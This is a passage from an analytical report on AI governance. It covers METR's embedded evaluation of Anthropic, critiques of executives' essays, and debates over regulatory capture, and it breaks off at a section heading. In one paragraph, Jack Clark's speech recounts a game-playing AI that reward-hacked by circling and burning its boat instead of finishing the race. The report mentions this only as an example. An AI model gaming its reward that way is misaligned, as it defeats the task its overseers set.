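Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet the independence rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

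### Karpf's objection

In mid-September, before METR's team had its new access, Karpf argued that the plan would fail. Amodei had cited banking as a precedent because government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that the monitoring works because it is backed by the threat of huge fines. Anthropic's evaluators would have neither a government requirement nor the threat of fines to support them.

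He then asked who would pay the evaluators, and how much. He kept seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, while its competitors offered top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay. If evaluators earned similar salaries, he thought, the money would come from funders with a deep stake in Anthropic. If they earned a fifth as much as equally skilled people working beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. In his view, the industry would either hire the evaluators away or outmatch them.

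Karpf thinks this resembles Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron more than banking. Andersen audited the energy company's books while earning large consulting fees from it. It approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and neither firm survived the scandal that broke in 2001. Karpf concludes that without government enforcement, an industry with this much money will capture its monitors. He also objects to letting companies shape their own oversight, even when their leaders mean well, because the companies can revise their proposals as soon as those get in the way. He would rather see regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively.

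Karpf's point about pay applies only partly to METR. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough to pay more than 170 people for a year at the entry-level rate Karpf quoted. But a single nine-figure pay package would cost more than that, so METR can compete for junior researchers, though probably not for the most sought-after engineers. As METR describes it, its ban on donations from AI companies' employees also does not address Karpf's worry about donors who have invested in those companies.

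### What METR found

The best reply to Karpf is what METR has published since he wrote. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

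METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In August, Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could also compare the public report with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put the figure just below two and considered a higher one plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

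An outsider with only the public report could not have made that comparison, and an evaluator captured by Anthropic would have had little reason to publish it. The comparison is early evidence from one evaluator, but it counts against Karpf's prediction that monitors without state backing will be useless.

However, readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to reveal that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out.

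METR had accepted weaker terms for its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The agreement let Anthropic veto the whole review, but the company did not remove a word. However, the reviewers had seen only the internal risk report. An evaluator with better access can report more that the company may want to hide, so the right to publish becomes more important.

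Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a trusted evaluator's verdict is a poor substitute for the evidence. In her view, the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to "verify" or "audit" safety in the usual sense, because companies do not make standard claims that a test could settle. She argues that other researchers therefore need to see the evidence and debate it. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

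### Terms that would answer Karpf

Securities law required Enron to have its accounts audited, but Enron chose and paid the auditor, and the legal requirement alone did not protect its shareholders. To answer Karpf, a law would have to require AI companies to give evaluators access, and also settle who appoints the evaluators, who pays them and what they may publish.

A compulsory levy on all frontier developers could pay for the work, with a neutral body distributing the money. Nguyen and colleagues would keep industry money out of the standards altogether but let companies pay for shared testing tools. They would also put multi-year funding and access to models in the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They suggest scholarships tied to a period of service, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules to slow the movement of staff into the industry. Ball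 suggests stricter rules for his private regulators, such as making staff sell their shares in AI companies and keeping people with recent industry jobs off the boards.

A law could adopt the random assignment of evaluators that Anthropic's June framework suggested. It could also require approval from the agency that assigns evaluators before any of them is dismissed. The agency could read evaluators' full reports and settle disputes over redactions, so that companies could protect real secrets without making the final decision about what counts as secret.

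OpenAI's dealings with outside evaluators show what a legal duty would add. In September, Altman matched Amodei's pledge to admit evaluators with employee-level access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but judged that the access fell short of Altman's promise. Without a legal duty, nobody could make OpenAI provide the rest.

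Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, which brings him closer to Karpf on that point. Illinois has legislated some of the compulsion that Karpf finds missing. From January 2028, its SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But if developers choose and pay the auditors, the auditors will have much the same reason to keep their client happy as Arthur Andersen had.

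## The case that executive essays create the authority they appear to express

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) argues that chief executives of AI companies partly create their companies' authority by describing humanity's future in public essays. Plans for auditing these companies take that authority as given. If he is right, auditors and disclosure rules will leave much of it intact.

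### Imaginaries and vanguard visions

Barkett takes his main idea, the sociotechnical imaginary, from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, two scholars of science and society. In 2009 they studied half a century of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea to understand how a country's sense of itself relates to its big technological projects (Nerlich, 2015). They used the term for the shared picture behind such projects. According to *Shaping the future*, by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, Jasanoff redefined it in 2015 as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to bring about.

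An imaginary can also involve refusing a technology. Austrians have come to picture their country as free of nuclear power and genetically modified food, and draw on that picture when judging new technologies, according to research described by the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard.

Stephen Hilgartner's term "vanguard vision" describes an earlier stage, when a small group close to a technology tells everyone else what it will mean. In the 2000s, when most people had never heard of synthetic biology, a few synthetic biologists described a future in which engineers would assemble living things from standard genetic parts. A vanguard vision becomes an imaginary only if institutions and the wider public take it up.

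Jasanoff and Kim mostly studied governments. The US government, for example, promoted nuclear power through its "Atoms for Peace" programme, and voters could remove the politicians responsible. Barkett worries that companies now promote technology in the same way, because nobody can vote out the head of OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Two essays from the autumn of 2024

Barkett compared two essays that chief executives had posted on their own websites. Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, is about a thousand words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, is by Barkett's estimate about ten thousand. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that looks at how writers' wording and omissions support someone's power, and found four moves in both essays.

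One of the rhetorical moves Barkett identifies is self-exemption, in which a writer criticises grand prophecy and then prophesies. Amodei writes that he dislikes hearing AI leaders talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then imagines AI defeating most diseases and perhaps doubling the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years. Barkett thinks the disclaimer makes the forecast more persuasive because the writer seems so reasonable, though he doesn't accuse Amodei of bad faith. His example from Altman is weaker because Altman doesn't criticise prophets. Altman concedes that AI "will not be an entirely positive story" and moves straight on to the "tremendous" upside. On that evidence, only Amodei's essay clearly contains the move.

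Both writers also make AI look inevitable, which Barkett calls teleological naturalization. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age as if AI were next in the series, and describes the path ahead as "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett points out that a path has a destination before anyone walks along it. Altman's summary of the research, "deep learning worked", leaves out the companies and investors who chose to bet on it. Amodei makes a moral argument that simple intuitions about fairness lead people towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could speed this up because "this is where humanity was already headed". Barkett concludes that an opponent of AI looks out of date in Altman's essay and close to morally mistaken in Amodei's.

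Barkett thinks the concessions in both essays change nothing, and he calls them qualified acknowledgment. On jobs, Altman writes that "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and reminds readers that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Amodei concedes more, listing five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including slow experiments and missing data. He still guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, and he is open to the idea of 1,000 years. Barkett regards these numbers as rhetoric because Amodei did not calculate them from a model.

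The last move, implicit indispensability, is to make a company seem necessary without saying so. Amodei ends by writing that "we", which could mean Anthropic or everyone, can play "some small role in making it real". Neither writer discusses his company's revenue or investors. Both describe AI as the answer to problems such as disease and poverty, so a critic of the companies seems to be keeping poor people from a cure. Barkett objects that those people appear in the essays only as beneficiaries and had no part in writing them.

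Barkett also thinks that the essay makes the companies' role look natural by naming no alternatives. But Amodei praises AlphaFold, a system from rival Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, and dedicates the essay to the 2024 Nobel laureates in chemistry, including Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. Barkett counts two mentions of Anthropic in the essay, but there are at least three before the acknowledgements.

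### Position or personality

Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist, their companies have different attitudes to risk, and as competitors they have reasons to sound different. Because their essays still share rhetorical moves, Barkett infers that their position leads them to write the same kind of essay. Both run lightly regulated companies with enormous commercial stakes, face a suspicious public, and need to explain why they should be the ones to build the technology.

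He claims less than his title suggests. He accepts that imitation, coordination and market pressure may explain part of the similarity. He also limits the compulsion to companies that work at the technical frontier, emphasise safety, address policymakers and describe the stakes as civilisational. He thinks only OpenAI and Anthropic meet all four conditions, which makes the claim easier to defend but leaves no third company to test it on. The two cases are also not independent, because Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and he published his essay only weeks after Altman's. Their shared professional background could have led them to write similar essays without any pressure from their position.

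A larger sample helps. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, identified 19 executives and investors with great power over AI. He then analysed 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject, including both of Barkett's essays. He coded individual sentences for excessive faith in technology as a solution to social problems, and for how the writer answered concerns about AI. Each code had a weight of one or two, and he adjusted the totals for length. He then calculated two scores:

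- Adherence = points for faith in technology − points against it
- Balance = the smaller of the two totals ÷ their sum

A text with 10 points for and 5 against would have an adherence of 5 and a balance of about 0.33. A balance of 0 means the text is completely one-sided, and 0.5 means the two sides are equal.

Some of his results support Barkett. In ten of the 14 texts, the writer described a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13, the writer acknowledged a risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. The exception was a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who acknowledged no concerns.

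But Pérez-Urbina also found wide differences between the writers. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* strongly and one-sidedly favoured technology. Pérez-Urbina classed *Machines of Loving Grace* as "Benign Techno-Optimism", because Amodei tempered his hopes with non-technical remedies and denied that technology brings progress by itself. Altman's other text in the sample, also from 2024, was only moderately favourable. Altman held the same job when he wrote both texts, so his position cannot explain the difference between them. Pérez-Urbina suggests that such variation may come from a text's audience and purpose.

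Pérez-Urbina's scoring is also skewed. Acknowledging a risk counts as one point against faith in technology, while proposing a technical solution counts as two points toward it. Someone who warns of a danger and suggests a technical safeguard therefore scores as more devoted to technology than someone who mentions neither. The 13 texts counted as fitting the pattern also include Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy, one of the texts most critical of faith in technology. If even that text fits, the pattern can't be used to tell which concessions are empty. Pérez-Urbina still doesn't clear Amodei, because he suspects that even tempered optimism could help keep the industry in charge of its own oversight.

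### Ordinary hedging, or a message to investors

Barkett rejects the objection that Amodei was merely hedging, as any careful writer would. He says a real hedge narrows the later claims, introduces genuine alternatives or still applies in the rest of the essay, and he thinks Amodei's opening disclaimers do none of these.

The part of the essay about government does better on the same test. Amodei saw "no strong reason" to think that AI would favour democracy and peace, and called the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He presented an "eternal 1991", a reference to the end of the Cold War, as an optimistic outcome that would be very difficult to reach. Barkett emphasises the phrase and reads it as a prediction of permanent democratic victory. Amodei was also openly less confident about politics than about biology, so this hedge did limit what he claimed.

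Amodei's essay contains more support for Barkett's point about inevitability than Barkett cites. Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail everything. He treats people who opt out of AI's benefits as a problem and likens them to the anti-vaccine movement, although he thinks it would be wrong to coerce them. He also lists nuclear power among the technologies held back by regulation or "misplaced fears". Austria's decision against nuclear power would count as an obstacle under that description.

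Another objection is that the essays are messages to people with money. The technology writer M.G. Siegler wondered whether Altman had published *The Intelligence Age* ahead of a funding round of more than $6 billion, but thought it more likely that he had timed it for the United Nations General Assembly, as a call for governments to provide resources. Barkett accepts that such essays can support a company's valuation and reduce its regulatory risk. But he thinks the objection takes the executive's interests for granted, because an executive who writes as a steward of humanity's future helps to create that role and then appears to speak for it.

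If the essays are only marketing, regulators might only need to make companies disclose their interests. If they create authority, Barkett wants forums where companies have to appear as businesses, with interests that others can contest on equal terms. Anthropic had to present itself that way in its S-1 filing, but only to investors. However, both explanations predict much the same essay, so close reading can't decide between them.

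### The four moves in an essay that asks for regulation

Barkett's theory should also apply to later essays, but Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is a hard case because it asks for the government to have the power to block AI releases. Self-exemption is the only part of the theory that still fits almost fully. Amodei denies that he warns about job losses in order to be a "prophet of doom". Yet he recalls that "we could see clearly where the exponential was going" when others saw something like a consumer app. He still writes as a prophet, though by June 2026 he could point to evidence that he had been right.

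Amodei still presents AI progress as inevitable, but less strongly, because he makes his forecast conditional on the scaling laws, the observed pattern by which more computing power produces more capable AI. He then compares American politics to Treebeard, the slow tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits must rouse before an army cuts down his forest. In this comparison, politics has to speed up, and slowing AI down is not an option. Three months later he asked the industry to slow down, so his position had not forced him to keep treating the pace as fixed.

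Most of Amodei's concessions now have consequences. He cites the risks he admits as reasons for wanting a power that could stop Anthropic's next release. His discussion of medicine follows the older pattern. He writes that "obviously" nobody wants snake-oil drugs or widespread safety incidents, then urges drug regulators to prepare to accept AI simulation in place of some experiments and warns them against "excessive skepticism".

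Amodei now makes Anthropic's importance explicit by naming the company, promoting its legislative proposal and citing the trust that elects most of its board as a model of accountability. Readers can see who is making the request and consider that when judging it. He also makes the company less central by noting that governments have employment data that Anthropic lacks. But he presents Anthropic as a responsible adviser and, as in 2024, doesn't mention its revenue or investors.

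In Barkett's defense, a policy proposal is a different kind of text from a vision of the future, and he deliberately compared essays of one kind. Anthropic's position had also changed, since several states had passed frontier AI laws by then. Both points are fair, but they make the theory harder to refute, because any essay that lacks the four moves can be classed as a different kind of text or attributed to a different position.

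### What readers made of the essays

Barkett acknowledges that he had no evidence of how anyone responded to the two essays. He calls them attempts to establish an imaginary and leaves open whether they succeeded. His title and some of his conclusions are bolder, since an essay creates authority only if other people grant it.

Journalists paid attention to executives' essays. Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* led with Altman's prediction that superintelligence could be "a few thousand days" away. Axios received Amodei's January 2026 essay before publication and covered it under the headline "Anthropic's warning to the world". Axios explained that the essay mattered because Anthropic had built some of the most advanced AI models. This suggests that much of Amodei's standing came from the models and existed before he wrote the essay. The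 Decoder was less deferential and compared his June essay to a Cold War playbook.

Some readers resisted too. In the comments on *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, several people complained that Amodei had underestimated how far AI would go. One thought he had chosen what to share to build "a positive narrative for AI", and guessed that Altman was doing roughly the same. These readers follow AI unusually closely, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the general public responds, but they show that people can take an executive's essay seriously without accepting his account.

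The essays also did not keep alternatives out of the debate, as Barkett feared they might. He wrote that alternatives such as a different pace of development "simply do not appear" in the essays, but other people still raised them, as in the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Lifland's call for a pause.

Evidence from officials would count for more than any of this. It would support Barkett if legislators adopted an executive's picture of the future after he published it, then gave his company a larger say in the rules because they had come to see it as a steward. It would count against Barkett if officials already held the same views, or if they borrowed an executive's ideas but gave his company no special role. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) looks for the influence of such narratives in Senate hearings. The US government's order restricting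 two of Anthropic's models, which Fudan University dates to the day after the June essay, at least shows that an admired essay doesn't protect its author's company from a regulator.

Researchers could test the effect on the public more directly by giving one group of people *Machines of Loving Grace*, a second group a plain product announcement by Amodei, and a third group the essay under an unknown writer's name. They could then ask everyone who should set the rules for AI. Barkett's theory predicts that the first group would give Anthropic the largest say. If the first two groups answered alike, the essay would have added nothing to the authority Amodei already had.

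## The case that warnings serve the companies' commercial interests

A simpler explanation than Barkett's is that executives warn about AI because worried governments write rules that suit the leading companies. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry's interests over the public's. Critics allege that alarm about AI leads to rules on licensing, testing or audits. Complying costs a small company about as much as a large one, so Anthropic or OpenAI can afford it but a start-up can't.

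### Why an industry might want regulation

The idea goes back to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He argued that powerful industries seek limits on entry rather than subsidies because new firms would rush in to share a subsidy. Quotas on imported oil, for example, cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners if they hadn't had to share it with newcomers. The public rarely stops such schemes because a small group of producers can organise more easily than millions of consumers (ProMarket, 2021).

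Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Another ProMarket essay, written fifty years after the article, objects that he "overclaims". The economist Sam Peltzman takes the milder view that even rules which improve health or safety can reduce competition, as summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). For example, American drug companies have to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

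A company could profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule keeps out a competitor. In an invented example, a large AI company has $10 billion in annual revenue. A start-up could take $200 million of those sales and make a $30 million profit, which would reduce the large company's profit by $100 million. The government then requires tests and audits that cost every company $50 million a year. That is 0.5% of the large company's revenue but 25% of the start-up's. The start-up would now lose $20 million a year, so it doesn't enter the market, and the large company spends $50 million to comply but avoids losing $100 million in profit.

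| Illustrative figures, per year | No rule | Rule for every company | Rule only above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up's profit | $30 million | None, because it stays out | $30 million |
| Profit the large company loses to the start-up | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Large company's compliance cost | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Large company's total loss | $100 million | $50 million | $150 million |

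The large company is $50 million better off if the rule applies to everyone, and $50 million worse off if small companies are exempt. SB 53 and Anthropic's June framework both look more like the exemption case in the last column, since their heaviest duties fall on companies with large revenues or research budgets. Stigler noticed that politics often favours small firms in this way. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%.

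### Sacks against Clark

The charge became a public quarrel in October 2025, after Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published the speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared people to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are creatures. He said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI had begun to help build its successors. He also recalled a 2016 experiment from his time at OpenAI, in which an AI playing a boat-racing game never finished the race because it could score more points by driving its boat in circles and setting it on fire. Clark thought today's language models had the same basic problem.

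The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, replied on X, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

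Clark's speech is weak evidence for Sacks's view. Clark asked for no licences and no limits on who could build AI. He wanted companies to listen more to labour groups and religious leaders, and he urged the public to demand information, saying, for example, "Force us to share economic data". A requirement to publish data is unlikely to keep a start-up out of the market. Clark did say that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a motive for spreading alarm. But he could want stronger rules without wanting rules that hurt Anthropic's competitors.

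Sacks's complaint about the states is better supported, because Anthropic had backed SB 53, which Newsom signed the month before. Yet a start-up that doesn't train frontier models has no duties under that law. Sacks also has a professional reason to object to AI rules, since venture capitalists own stakes in start-ups. That doesn't make him wrong, but his motives are open to the same suspicion he directed at Anthropic.

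In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called the accusation convenient for some of Anthropic's rivals. After years of reporting on companies, he judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also reported a criticism from Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, that doesn't depend on their motives. Shapira accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried, but thinks the company makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

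The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* claimed in its headline that Amodei's "doomsday fears conveniently crush his competition". Critics like Sacks want fewer rules, and capture theory gives them a reason, because an industry gains less from capturing an agency that has no power over who enters the market. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more carefully that lawmakers who hurry to protect people from AI may expose them to regulatory capture instead, and that the danger is greater than usual because AI changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

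### Critics who want stronger rules

Other critics also suspect the companies' motives but want stricter public control. After Amodei's June essay, a climate reporter in The New Republic compared AI companies' proposals to the oil industry's climate promises. Shell, Saudi Aramco and others declared support for an effective climate agreement before the 2015 Paris talks, and many producers backed a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce. They kept lobbying against laws they disliked, and the industry later retreated from most of its climate plans.

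The reporter accepted that Amodei might believe his warnings, but objected that executives who claim a special understanding of a dangerous technology make it seem that nobody else could regulate it. The reporter called for "stringent regulations" and urged readers to treat Amodei and Altman as businessmen with a financial interest in the outcome.

Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argued in the New York Times in May 2023 that existing laws on fraud, collusion and discrimination already applied to AI. AI companies had no hand in writing those laws, so enforcing them avoids one route to capture. Some critics want to go much further. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* calls for worker organising and a "zero-trust" policy agenda. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) proposes an openly anti-capitalist approach, with democratic control over the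 infrastructure behind AI.

Sacks fears that industry influence will lead to strict rules that keep start-ups out, while The New Republic fears it will lead to rules that leave the companies' business model alone.

### What studies of capture have found

An early study suggests that weak rules are the bigger worry. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about general-purpose AI policy, mostly in the United States. The participants included one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, and people from ten civil society organisations, four of them in Europe. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

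| Channel | How it works | Interviews that cited it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby, meet officials privately and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
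| Status | Policymakers defer to people with technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or news outlets | 7 |

Most participants worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. They described companies telling policymakers that America had to avoid regulation to win a race with China, or that safety rules would stop innovation. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought that companies weren't yet seeking protection from rivals because their products hadn't yet succeeded commercially. That reason no longer applies to Anthropic, which was nearing a $1 trillion valuation by June 2026, according to The New Republic. Another thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

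A former congressional staffer described a less obvious commercial motive. Large companies may ask for laws that require what they already do, because such laws cost them little and force competitors to catch up. This explanation fits SB 53's treatment of safety frameworks better than Sacks's does.

The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. Wei and colleagues also excluded anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so they heard little of the industry's side. Most of their participants did not think US policy was already captured.

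In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They collected 25 themselves and took the other 75 from Reuters' coverage around three AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. They found 249 instances of conduct such as lobbying, evading existing laws and hiring former officials. The most common justification, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. None of the 11 recurring justifications was that AI might cause a catastrophe. These results depend heavily on judgement, since the two people who read each article initially chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100. News reports also can't show whether the conduct changed any law.

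Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). After adjusting for comment length, they found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. This is at odds with the fear that companies capture regulators by swamping them with technical material that nobody else can match. The researchers found little sign that public comments alone let companies capture regulators, though they didn't study private meetings, where companies may have more influence.

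Ball points out that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Together with the studies, this suggests that an AI company is more likely to seek weak rules than a licensing system to exclude start-ups. But none of this evidence covers Amodei's unusual request for a regulator that could stop his own company's work.

### What the companies' behaviour shows

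Defenders of the warnings often reply that most technology executives have played down the danger. In a 2016 interview, Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and in the New Yorker that year Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. If alarm reliably made money, one would expect more of these executives to encourage it. This is good evidence against an industry-wide scheme, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose interests differ from theirs. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more companies build AI.

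Some companies that warned of danger also fought rules to reduce it. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models. The following year, OpenAI joined Google and Meta in opposing SB 1047. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors had reason to support that bill, so their opposition is evidence against Sacks's theory. The opposition better fits The New Republic's comparison with oil companies, because a warning can make a company look responsible while its lobbyists resist a law. But OpenAI preferred federal rules, and a company can sincerely fear AI and still think a particular bill is bad.

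Anthropic has taken steps that appear costly. It postponed its next model's pretraining and let METR publish criticism of its risk report. Its support for regulation also brought it into conflict with the White House, and a 2025 column by Lee was headlined *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. A company that hoped for favours from federal regulators would normally avoid such a fight. But Amodei has said that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, so part of the cost may be an investment. Outsiders also don't know how much money the pretraining delay will cost, and it will cost less if rivals slow down too.

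### Rules that cost a company more than its rivals

A better test of sincerity is whether a company supports rules that would cost it more than its competitors. A company that only wanted a commercial advantage would oppose such a rule, while one that feared the danger might accept the loss. Both kinds of company would support a rule that hurt competitors more, so supporting it reveals nothing about motive. The rule must also have a real chance of becoming law, because a company risks little by endorsing a hopeless proposal, such as a carbon tax that could never pass. The New Republic thought many of Amodei's ideas were unlikely to be adopted while Donald Trump was president.

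By this test, Amodei's support for tighter controls on chips and distillation is no evidence of sincerity, because those controls mostly hurt Anthropic's competitors, particularly in China. Backing SB 53 is only slightly better evidence, since the law required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing.

Amodei's proposals of November 2026 are more informative. They include a compulsory wait before a company uses a new model to improve the next one. This would slow Anthropic most if its models speed up its research more than its competitors' models speed up theirs. METR has estimated the speedup at Anthropic, but nobody has published comparable estimates for its competitors.

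A government power to block training would also affect the leading company first, because that company would usually be the first to reach a dangerous capability. This is the best evidence that Amodei means what he says, but it isn't conclusive. His capability thresholds would help Anthropic if it is as good at safety as it believes, and, as Karpf pointed out, a slower race can benefit the leader.

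OpenAI's June framework, which includes no veto over releases, is weaker evidence that the company believes its warnings. The warnings could still be true, since OpenAI may simply disagree with Amodei about the remedy. The test is just as useful for executives who offer reassurance. Huang's defence of open models suits Nvidia's business, and Amodei's support for chip controls suits Anthropic's, so neither position is good evidence of what the man believes.

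### How sincere warnings can lead to captured rules

Sincere warnings can still lead to bad rules. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained this problem in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists' sincere objections helped the bootleggers by giving the laws a respectable public purpose.

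The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. But both roles can exist inside one company. Clark can be sincerely afraid of AI while colleagues responsible for Anthropic's business prefer whichever safety rule costs the company least. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that others with more selfish aims could co-opt a company's genuine support for regulation, perhaps by accident.

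Regulatory capture becomes easier once a warning has led lawmakers to start drafting rules. A law against dangerous models needs definitions, thresholds and tests. Companies have experts who can spend months on these details, while most voters have no time to follow the drafting. Yandle noticed that regulators have their own reasons to choose simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. In AI, a uniform testing requirement could protect the public from a dangerous model and still cost a small developer a much greater share of its revenue than a large one.

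A warning that a company makes out of self-interest can also lead to a good rule. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, regulatory capture requires both industry influence and a result that harms the public interest. A testing law that prevented a catastrophe at a reasonable cost wouldn't count as capture just because Anthropic had proposed it and made money from it. Lawmakers therefore have to judge who must obey a proposed rule, what it would cost a new competitor and who could later weaken it.

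Policymakers can hardly regulate AI without talking to the companies. One contributor to Semafor's *Debatable* warned that shutting the industry out would produce "ignorant policy", but also wanted academics, government and voters involved. Wei and colleagues recommend hiring more technical staff in government, funding research from outside the industry, and involving outside groups before anyone drafts a bill. By the time a proposal is public, the company that wrote it may already have chosen the definitions that others will debate.

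## Do public statements change what governments take up?

A company's definitions matter only if officials take up its proposal, and they haven't taken up most proposals from AI executives. When a government has acted soon after a statement, something else, such as an accident or a private meeting, usually explains the timing at least as well.

### Policy windows and a test of influence

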